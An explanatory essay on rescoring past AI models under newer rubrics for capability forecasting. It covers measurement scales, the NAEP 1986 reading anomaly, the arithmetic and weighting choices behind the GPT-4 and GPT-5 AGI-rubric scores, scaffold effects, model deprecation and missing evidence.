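# Scoring past AI systems by today's standards: how it is done and how it misleads

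## What rescoring is and why forecasters do it

People who forecast the progress and dangers of artificial intelligence work largely from trend lines. They plot the scores of systems from different years against release dates, fit a line and extend it. Drawing such a line from 2019 to today is difficult because no test has stayed in use, unchanged and informative, for the whole period. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, could continue a passage of text plausibly for a few paragraphs. The tests that could distinguish it from its rivals are close to useless now because current systems score near the ceiling, which testers call saturation. GPT-2 and its contemporaries would score zero on the tests that can distinguish current systems, such as programming jobs that would take a professional a day.

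Forecasters usually get around this by rescoring, which means giving a past AI system a new score on a test or rubric created or revised after the system's release. A rubric is a written set of criteria, with weights or levels, that a grader uses to score a system. The alternative is to use the release-time score, which the system got under the standards in place when it came out.

In an invented example, a 2023 model answers 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly, so its release-time score is 60%. Three years later, the test's makers find that 20 questions had wrong or ambiguous answer keys and remove those questions. The model had earned credit on only 2 of them, so its original answers now score 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. A 2026 model scores 75% on the cleaned test. The gain over three years is 15 points using the scores as first published, but only 2.5 points if the old model is rescored.

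Whether to use the release-time score or the rescored one depends on the question. The release-time score is the right one for judging what a developer could reasonably have believed about a model at launch, because rescoring uses knowledge that nobody had then. Forecasters mostly want to know how fast capability has grown, whether the growth is speeding up, and when it might reach a level that worries them. They need scores that are comparable across years, which release-time scores rarely are.

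### Three routes to a new score

Any score depends on the system, the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it as an agent), the test, and the human or machine grader who marks the results. A rescorer can rerun the old system on a new test, regrade its stored outputs, or judge it from documents. These methods differ in how many of the four factors stay the same.

| Route | System | Scaffold | Test | Grader |
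|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run it again | Fixed, if the same version survives | The rescorer's choice | New, the same for every system | New, the same for every system |
| Grade stored outputs again | Fixed | Fixed, as it was | Fixed, as it was | New |
| Judge from documents | Known only by description | Varies from document to document | Varies from document to document | New |

Running the old system again gives the cleanest comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this when it revised its time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%). The rescorer still has to choose a scaffold. If a 2023 model is run in a 2026 scaffold, its score measures what it could have done with tools that did not yet exist. If it stays in its 2023 scaffold, the trend line from 2023 to 2026 includes improvements in scaffolds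 as well as models. Either line can be honest, but one that uses old scaffolds for some models and new ones for others is hard to interpret.

Regrading stored outputs has a different advantage. The outputs are unchanged, so any difference between the old score and the new one comes from the grader or the rubric. But this method can only assess answers to questions the model was asked at the time. If testers in 2022 never asked a model to find a flaw in a piece of software, their records contain no direct evidence of whether it could.

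Judging from documents is the weakest of the three methods, but sometimes it is the only one available. Developers retire models, and some things forecasters care about, such as the safety precautions a company took before a launch, produce no output to grade. The scorer then reads papers, developers' reports and news accounts, and assigns a level. A document that doesn't mention a dangerous ability is hard to score, because the developer may have tested for the ability and found nothing, never tested for it, or found it and chosen not to report it.

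### What the numbers allow a forecaster to claim

The rescoring route also affects what kind of number it produces. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted measurements by how much information their numbers carry, and three of his categories matter here.

With an ordinal scale, a forecaster can say that one system is better than another, but not how much better. Finishing places in a marathon are ordinal, for example, because they show that one runner beat another but not whether the gap was a stride or ten minutes. Safety levels and most document-based ratings are also ordinal.

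On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. It therefore makes sense to say that one gain is twice as large as another, but not that one system is twice as good as another. Temperature in Celsius is an example. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

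A ratio scale has both equal units and a true zero. It is the only kind of scale on which a forecaster can say "twice as much". Duration is an example, since a four-hour train journey lasts twice as long as a two-hour one whether you measure in hours or seconds.

A growth rate requires more than an ordering, which is easy to forget when the levels are numbered. Suppose a rubric puts the leading systems of 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026 at Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. A chart would show a straight line rising half a level a year. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order would be the same but the chart would show exponential growth. If they were numbered 1, 5, 7 and 8, progress would appear to be slowing. Nothing in the evidence favours one numbering over another, so a slope through ordinal levels mostly reflects how someone numbered them. To say that progress has sped up, a forecaster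 needs at least an interval scale. A percentage growth rate or a doubling time requires a ratio scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are only interval scales, so the same rise from 10°C to 20°C is an increase of 100% in Celsius and 36% in Fahrenheit.

Common AI scores do not fit neatly into these types. The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is a ratio scale for the number of questions answered, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability, because the questions that take a model from 40% to 50% can be far easier than those that take it from 85% to 95%. A time horizon is a duration, so one can be twice as long as another, but the system with the longer horizon is not necessarily twice as capable in any useful sense.

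### The 1986 reading anomaly

Educational testers had trouble with a changing measure decades before AI forecasters did. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US Congress requires, has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969, partly to find out whether each cohort knows more or less than the last. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) traces its history. In 1983 a new contractor, the Educational Testing Service, took over and redesigned it. The new scale used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, so that testers could replace old questions and still compare scores over time. The contractor also shuffled blocks of questions into many booklets, so a given question might come early for one child and late for another. This design assumed that children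 would respond to a question the same way wherever it appeared.

The 1986 reading results put that assumption in doubt. Compared with 1984, the scores of 17-year-olds fell sharply, those of 9-year-olds fell by less, and those of 13-year-olds rose slightly. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, explained why NAEP's staff did not believe the decline was real. Archie Lapointe, the executive director, reasoned that everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size. The 13-year-olds' scores looked normal, as did the scores in other subjects. Test publishers and state assessment offices told officials that their own tests had shown nothing similar. NAEP held back its trend report and looked for a fault. One possible explanation was that children had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded.

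Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes in procedure between the two years as the cause, or estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had. Anyone rescoring AI systems is likely to face the same difficulty, because when the test and the test-takers have both changed, reanalysing the two sets of results may never separate the effects of the two changes.

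New data helped in 1988, when NAEP gave the 1984 test to one group of students and the 1986 test to a similar group. Testers call this a bridge study. Because the groups are alike, any difference in their results beyond sampling error comes from the tests. NAEP had to use the students of 1988 because the 9-year-olds of 1984 were by then 13. An AI evaluator who still has an old model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can give the new test to that same model.

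The Education Department had meanwhile appointed a panel of 15, chaired by Haertel, and most of its members blamed the test too. According to Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, they noted that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and that students had to answer more background questions. The panel suspected that these changes hurt weaker readers most, since the spread between low and high scorers had widened. It also doubted the 1984 baseline, because school reforms in 1983 may have caused a temporary jump in dropouts, which would have raised the average score of the 17-year-olds who stayed. Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

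Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the results of the bridge in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that the apparent declines probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Haertel explains that questions had moved to other places in the booklets and appeared next to different questions. The reanalysis still showed a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and a return to the 1984 level by 1988, which the report described as "not fully understood". NAEP again kept the 1986 results out of its trend. "When measuring change, do not change the measure" became a maxim among testers, and Haertel credits the lesson to Albert Beaton.

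### How an unchanged measure goes stale

Beaton conceded in the next sentence that nobody can follow this rule exactly. NAEP came close for a while. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that, after the anomaly, NAEP separated a main assessment, which could change with the curriculum, from a long-term trend assessment that kept the same booklets and procedures. Zwick (1992) called the problem behind this split one of NAEP's basic dilemmas: how to measure change while keeping up with advances in curriculum and testing.

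The long-term test stayed virtually the same through the 1990s, and Haertel concludes that the result was "cumulative obsolescence", which may have made the test worse at measuring change. The objectives for the first mathematics assessment, in 1972-73, included computation with a slide rule for 17-year-olds. If NAEP had kept asking slide-rule questions, scores on them would presumably have collapsed as calculators spread, and a change of equipment would have appeared in the trend line as a decline in mathematics. The governing board dropped the long-term trend in science after 1999 because much of the content was seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements.

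A question can also get easier while its wording stays the same. Kolen repeats Zwick's example of a question about acid rain that NAEP asked in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. More students answered it correctly over time, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they understood more science. The same can happen with AI tests, because questions and answers circulate on the web and can end up in the training data of later models. A later model may then recall an answer that an earlier model had to work out.

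Testers eventually have to update a stale test, and even a careful update can make old and new scores hard to compare. In 2004 NAEP revised its long-term assessment and ran the old and new procedures side by side. For 9-year-olds in reading, Haertel reports, the new procedures lowered the average from 219 to 216 on a 500-point scale. The difference was 1 point at the 90th percentile and 7 at the 10th, mainly because new accommodations for students with disabilities had brought in children whom the old procedures excluded. Adding 3 points to every later score would not have corrected for this uneven difference, and NAEP started a new trend line instead. A revised AI test may need the same caution, because a change that barely affects the scores of strong systems can greatly affect those of weak systems, which in a long trend are mostly the old ones.

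### A trend from the measure, or a change it hides

Rescoring can create a false trend or hide a real one. A false trend can appear when graders become stricter over the years, or when only the newest models get the best scaffold. Scores on a saturated test stay flat even as systems improve, because the test can no longer distinguish between them.

Guarding against the first error can lead to the second, because an analyst who has learned to distrust surprising results may explain away a real jump. Haertel saw this danger in 1988. If a surprise only makes people "look for other explanations", he told Rothman's newspaper, the assessment is "not doing us much good". The reading anomaly may contain both errors. For 17-year-olds, the test appears to have turned a slight dip into a drop that nobody could believe. For 13-year-olds, the original comparison showed a slight rise where the reanalysis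 found a slight fall. Lapointe had cited the 13-year-olds' scores as a reason to think the other results were wrong, because the small rise looked so ordinary.

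## Choosing a rubric and holding it fixed

Beaton's maxim about not changing the measure helps only people who already have a measure worth keeping. There was no agreed measure of AI systems' general ability when *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rubric for it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult, and sets AGI at 100% on its scale. It scores OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%.

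GPT-4's score is a rescoring, since the rubric came out more than two years after the model. It makes a good worked example because Hendrycks and colleagues published the marks for every part of the rubric, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and see how much of the 30-point gain depends on the choices behind it.

### Where the ten abilities come from

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology. The theory rests on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together across people. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow skills below those. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. Borrowing from this literature was unusual. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated general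 intelligence in machines without referring to research on testing it in people.

Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the rubric, published a list of 16 broad human abilities in 2009. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the rubric as that list minus six physical or sensory abilities, but the two match less closely than that. In their appendices, Hendrycks and colleagues combine two kinds of knowledge into one ability and split long-term memory, a single entry on McGrew's list, into storage and retrieval.

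How a rubric divides up abilities affects the score, even when every ability has equal weight. Here each of the ten abilities counts for 10%, so splitting long-term memory into two abilities gives it a fifth of the score. If it had been counted as one ability out of nine, GPT-4 would have scored 28% and GPT-5 61%.

### How a model earns its marks

Each ability breaks down into parts worth a few points each, and many parts have a pass mark. A model earns 2 points for common sense if it gets more than 85% on a test about everyday physics and more than 80% on one about everyday morality, with no partial credit. It earns 2 for deduction if it reaches 86%, about human level, on a set of logic puzzles called LogiQA 2.0. To earn the 4 points for avoiding made-up answers, it must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in a factual quiz.

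These pass marks don't settle every case. A top grade on the AP Chemistry exam, which American high-school students take, is enough to show proficiency in chemistry if the model hasn't memorised the answers, but a lower grade doesn't rule proficiency out. A model that fails either of two tests for theory of mind (working out what other people believe) gets no points for it, but passing both doesn't guarantee the points. Some parts, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, have no numerical mark. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

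The paper does not explain how it graded GPT-4, including whether the model was run again or the scores came from published results. This matters for vision, where GPT-4 got zero on the grounds that it could not perceive or generate images. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, and released that feature to ChatGPT users in September 2023. Under the rubric, a model earns 2 points if it is proficient at one of five perception tasks, such as captioning pictures. If the September version could have done that, GPT-4's total would rise to 29% and the gain would shrink to 28 points. The label "GPT-4 (2023)" is therefore too imprecise for a trend, because it covers versions with and without image input.

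### What the 30 points consist of

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
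| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

A third of the gain, 10 points, comes from vision and hearing. Someone forecasting the effects of AI on work would want to include those points in the trend, because a system that can see and hear can do more jobs. Someone asking how fast models have improved at thinking might not, because the points partly reflect OpenAI's decision to add new kinds of input.

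If this second forecaster drops both senses, eight abilities remain, worth 80 points. GPT-4 scores 27 of those points, or 34%, and GPT-5 scores 47, or 59%. The gain between the two models falls from 30 percentage points to 25.

Another forecaster might drop speed, because it depends partly on the hardware, and both kinds of long-term memory, because users can make up for them with notes and search tools. Now GPT-4 has 20 points out of 70 and GPT-5 has 50, and the gain is 43 points. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. A straight line through two points is a bad way to forecast anything, but extending it shows how much the choice of weights can matter:

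| Abilities counted | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain in points | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 27% | 57% | 30 | Early 2029 |
| Without vision and hearing | 34% | 59% | 25 | Mid-2029 |
| Without speed and long-term memory | 29% | 71% | 43 | Spring 2027 |

The marks haven't changed here, and each choice of weights is defensible, which is why weights chosen after the fact are hard to trust. A forecaster who has seen the marks knows which abilities changed and can find a good reason to keep or drop them, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Dropping the abilities that didn't change will always make progress look faster, and their lack of change makes them easy to dismiss as uninformative.

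### Zeros and full marks

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on long-term memory storage. The grader teaches the model something, such as a list of 10 to 20 words, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it to recall the material in a new session with external tools turned off. The pass mark for the word list is 90%, so both models would have scored zero even if GPT-5 had remembered half the words and GPT-4 none. This is a floor effect, in which a test fails to separate weak systems because they all score near zero.

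The zeros for memory storage are probably fair, since neither model's weights change as people use it. GPT-5 can take in much longer documents than GPT-4 could, but Hendrycks and colleagues give no storage credit for this because they regard it as a way of compensating for missing memory.

GPT-4's zero on reasoning is a bigger problem, because a model that gets 80% on the logic puzzles earns nothing for deduction, the same as one that guesses at random. The 7-point rise, the largest in the table, may therefore be a long, gradual improvement that showed up only when it crossed the pass marks. Adding older models would make this worse. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would probably both score close to zero on most of the ten abilities, so a line through all four models would stay nearly flat for years and then rise sharply. Much of that apparent acceleration would come from where the pass marks are.

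GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Together with reasoning, these abilities account for 17 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, but they can add only 3 more. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks, 23 are in speed and the two kinds of long-term memory, where it made no progress over GPT-4. Even if AI kept improving at the same pace, there would be no particular reason to expect the total to keep rising at the same rate.

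A third data point would help, but the website Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the rubric still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, also relies on the scores they published in 2025. Newer models have had plenty of tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with several proposed standards for AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model explores unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone adding Astra to the trend would have to decide which set-up to use, and the rubric doesn't specify one for every ability.

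### Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting isn't neutral, because it amounts to a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, given time. A system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, however fast it is. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability by its importance to the rest:

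weight = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s

Here g is how closely the ability tracks general intelligence in people, s is a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it, and λ, between 0.6 and 0.9, sets the balance between g and s. The g values add up to 1 across the ten abilities, and so do the s values.

Reynolds also gives some illustrative weights, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed. With these weights, the published marks give GPT-4 30% and GPT-5 64%, a gain of 34 points. Oddly, the weights cut memory storage to 7%, although it is Reynolds's main example of an ability that matters more than others. They come largely from studies of people, almost all of whom can form memories. Hendrycks and colleagues use equal weights because of this kind of mismatch. Reasoning scores predict people's performance on other cognitive tests, but this may not hold for AI systems, so they prefer to stay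 agnostic about which abilities matter most. That seems defensible to me as a starting point, though choosing the ten abilities already involves some judgment about what matters.

In an average, a very high score in one ability can hide a zero in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with such a gap isn't general at all. Fourati instead uses a family of averages, each computed by raising every score to a power p, taking the mean, and then taking the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the limit as p approaches 0) is 30, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) is 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

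This makes progress look slower when measured in points but faster when measured as a ratio. The gain falls to 17 points, while GPT-5's score is now more than three times GPT-4's, compared with twice under the ordinary average.

Zeros are also a problem for this method, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. With that substitution, the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten published scores is about 15%. Replacing its one zero with 1% instead would raise the result to 39%, although no grader could tell 0% from 1% on an ability worth 10 points. If GPT-5 improved only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%, its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%, while its ordinary mean would rise from 57% to 60%. This is a serious drawback for a trend line, because the largest jump would come whenever the last zero disappeared.

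Fourati points out that the new scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 scored 18% or 10% depending on the version. This is weak support, since test designers can make a test as hard as they like.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that the total could mislead, since a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside it. They favor the simple sum because it rewards breadth. A sum is also useful to forecasters because anyone can see which abilities produced the 30 points and change any weights they dislike.

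### Scoring against a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework that has no total score. Its ten parts differ from the ten above. They include attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, but not speed, which evaluators would measure separately. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score on each part would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. The framework is so far only a proposal, and the paper illustrates it with hypothetical systems.

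Comparing systems with real people gives "human level" a clearer meaning than a pass mark does, and it avoids a sharp cutoff between 85% and 86%. But percentiles can also create a false trend. Suppose people's scores on a 100-question test follow a bell curve, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Seven successive models answer 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 questions correctly, which puts them at roughly the 0.1, 2, 16, 50, 84, 98 and 99.9 percentiles. Each model improves on the last by 10 questions, but the percentiles make this steady progress look like rapid acceleration followed by a slowdown.

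The human sample also has to stay fixed. If evaluators recruited a better-educated group in 2030, every model's percentile would drop. They would need to either keep using the old group or rescore the old models against the new one.

### When the words stay the same

Rubric drift is a change over time in the criteria or in how strictly people apply the same wording. Changes in wording are easier to catch because a reader can compare the two versions. Artificial Analysis ranks AI models on an index built from several tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the current tests separately from the "legacy" ones, so readers can at least see that scores based on different sets aren't comparable.

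A change in strictness leaves no such trace. The AGI rubric allows such changes because Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks and let testers use the best tests available at the time. They do this for a good reason, which is that fixed sets of questions leak into training data and saturate. Suppose, though, that GPT-5 earned its 2 points for deduction by getting 88% on LogiQA 2.0, and a tester in 2027 switches to harder puzzles, on which it gets 80%. If the pass mark stays at 86%, GPT-5's total drops from 57% to 55%, although neither the model nor the definition of deduction has changed. If the tester gives the new puzzles only to new models, those models face a stricter standard than GPT-5 did, and the trend understates progress.

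Writing criteria down early doesn't fully prevent standards from shifting. In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester applied criteria it had published 13 months before to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* passed the model on self-learning but noted that the model loses what it learns at the end of a run. Under the AGI rubric, such learning scores zero for memory storage. A stricter reader of Forrester's own criterion might have failed the model on the same evidence. Graders can also become stricter or more lenient without noticing, and a company can redefine a numbered safety level while keeping the number.

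### What a trend needs from its rubric

A criterion is useful for rescoring only if a grader can tell from evidence about the old system whether it was met. Parts of the AGI rubric meet this standard. OpenAI published GPT-4's AP exam grades in 2023, so a grader can check several of the knowledge points without running the model. Other parts require running it, such as counting the uses for a pencil it can list in a minute. The reasoning marks depend partly on two private sets of pattern puzzles. Keeping them private prevents models from training on the answers, but outsiders then can't check GPT-4's score of zero. Burnell and colleagues suggest having an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results, which would help.

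Forecasters should fix the weights before they see any scores, and publish the score for each part so that others can try different weights. If they later change the weights, they can apply the new ones to every system and show both lines. Reynolds recommends something similar, reporting the equal-weight score next to the reweighted one, with a range for different values of λ. The choice of weights hardly matters when the lines are close, but if they differ as much as 25 and 43 points, the total can't support a precise growth rate.

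It also matters who can change the rubric. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes checking any definition of AGI for who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold. A developer that could revise the rubric for its own models would be tempted to do so in their favor. Whoever can revise it should number each version and archive it with its tests, pass marks and scores. Without this record, even a small revision can cause confusion. GPT-5's score changed from 58% to 57%, but the discussion section of *A Definition of AGI* still gives 58%, and Fourati's calculations start from that figure.

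## Recovering evidence about old systems

A carefully archived rubric is of little use without evidence about the old systems, and that evidence disappears quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, but OpenAI is withdrawing both models. Its notice to customers, copied on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December. After that, outsiders who doubt the scores will mostly have to rely on what people wrote down at the time.

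### What survives

Models with published weights are the easiest to rescore, because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019. Meta published Llama 2's weights in 2023, and *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an experiment on 74 altered copies of that model. But OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4. A trend based only on open models is easy to reproduce, but it tracks systems that were usually some way behind the best.

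Developers withdraw closed models largely because of cost, which grows roughly in line with the number of models they serve. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This preserves the evidence but doesn't give outsiders access to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, after which requests to it fail. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

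Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid subscribers can still use the model, and researchers can request it through the API (the service that lets outside programs send questions to a model). Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there for rescoring.

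OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, though it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The policy doesn't mention preserving weights.

| Model | Released | What outsiders can reach in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Everything, since the weights are public |
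| GPT-4 | 2023 | Nothing through the standard API |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | The model, by subscription or on request |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Nothing through Anthropic's API since 30 November |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | The model, until 11 December |

When a retired model is no longer available, silently redirecting calls to a newer one is worse than returning an error message, because the person rescoring the old model may not realize it is gone. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026), Google planned to start redirecting calls for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models on 1 December. Anyone who didn't notice the change would record a newer model's score under an older model's name, and the trend would understate the progress between the two.

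When a model is no longer available, as was the case for some when METR (2026) revised its time horizons, the next best evidence is a stored transcript, but transcripts also get lost. OpenAI scheduled its Evals product, a tool for testing models, to close on 30 November 2026, and developers who did not copy their results elsewhere have probably lost them.

Published scores last longer but often lack the details needed for rescoring. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that tested language models in medicine, law and other fields. Only 18.4% of those with readable full text gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Many named the model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. Press accounts tend to be even vaguer.

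Guesses about these details can change a result. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and sets GPT-5 at 150. When a paper gave no test date, they usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median lag was 10.45 points overall, but only 3.52 among the 746 usable papers that stated a date. The two groups may differ in other ways, since researchers who record dates may also choose newer models, but most of the larger figure depends on assumed dates.

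### How much help to give an old model

If the old model still runs, whoever rescores it has to choose the level of elicitation, meaning the effort spent on prompts, tools and settings to bring out its best performance. Release-time elicitation shows what people could do with the model then, while present-day elicitation shows what abilities were latent in it. Latent ability matters for safety because someone who stole a model's weights could keep improving the tools around it for years.

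*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the difference. It expressed the benefit of a new technique as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model without the technique would need to match the score of a model with it. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20.

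Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5. They took the figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. Many of the gains applied to only one kind of task.

METR (2024) separated the developer's contribution to GPT-4's performance from the tester's. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded at 5% of METR's tasks. The June 2023 version, after that training, succeeded at 30%. METR's work on prompts, tools and choosing between possible actions raised this to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance. Most of the measured gain came from training that an outside tester usually can't repeat, so a retest in a modern scaffold may still miss some latent ability.

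The scaffold can matter much more than it did there. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33% in their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use it reached 62.2%. If a later model scored 75% with a good scaffold, the gain would be about 42 points over the first score but only 13 over the second. Both of the old scores date from within about a year of the model's release, so even an estimate of what people could do with it at the time depends on whose scaffold is used.

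Scaffolds still matter for newer models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, or by 14 if runs that hit a software bug counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but they did not consistently do so. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

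Other recent comparisons found that the scaffold had almost no effect. In February, METR (2026) tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, and neither did significantly better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three open models, each run in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, and the model explained 2.7%.

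These findings are compatible if the large differences come mainly from weak scaffolds. METR noticed in 2024 that two public scaffolds did worse than its own basic one with the same model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks varied by 27 points across four scaffolds, and the same scaffold was the worst for all three models tested. The 27-point gap is only 4 tasks, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

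Moving an old model from its crude release-time scaffold to a competent modern one may therefore matter more than which modern one is chosen. A modern scaffold won't always help, because some techniques work only on sufficiently large models, as Davidson and colleagues found. If the old model still runs, a forecaster can test it with both the old and modern scaffolds and draw two trend lines. The gap between them shows how much of the progress came from scaffolds.

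### When evidence is missing

Suppose a rubric has ten items, and the surviving records cover six of them for an old system. It passed three. There are three obvious ways to score it:

- Counting the missing items as failures gives 3 out of 10, or 30%.
- Dropping them gives 3 out of 6, or 50%.
- Counting them as passes gives 7 out of 10, or 70%.

The first and last figures are bounds. The system's full score must lie between 30% and 70%, however it would have done on the four missing items. The range is always as wide as the share of missing items, here 40%. If a new system with complete records scores 80%, the gain is between 10 and 50 points. Over four years, that is 2.5 to 12.5 points a year, and we can't learn much about the speed of progress from so wide a range.

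The 50% figure assumes that the old system would have passed the missing items as often as the recorded ones. That is unlikely if its developer mostly ran tests it expected the system to pass.

A forecaster can avoid this assumption by scoring both systems on only the six recorded items. If the new system passes five of them, the score on those items rises from 50% to 83%, a gain of 33 points. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't cover the other four abilities.

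Related evidence can also narrow the bounds. If the old system failed at an hour-long programming task, a grader can reasonably infer that it would have failed at a day-long one. Two such inferred failures would lower the upper bound to 50% and put the gain between 30 and 50 points.

Counting missing items as failures is especially risky in a long trend, because older systems usually have thinner records. Suppose the systems of 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026 could each pass half of a ten-item rubric. The records cover 4, 6, 8 and 10 items respectively, and half of each system's recorded results are passes. If missing items count as failures, the scores are 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the rise comes entirely from better record-keeping.

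### Which results people record

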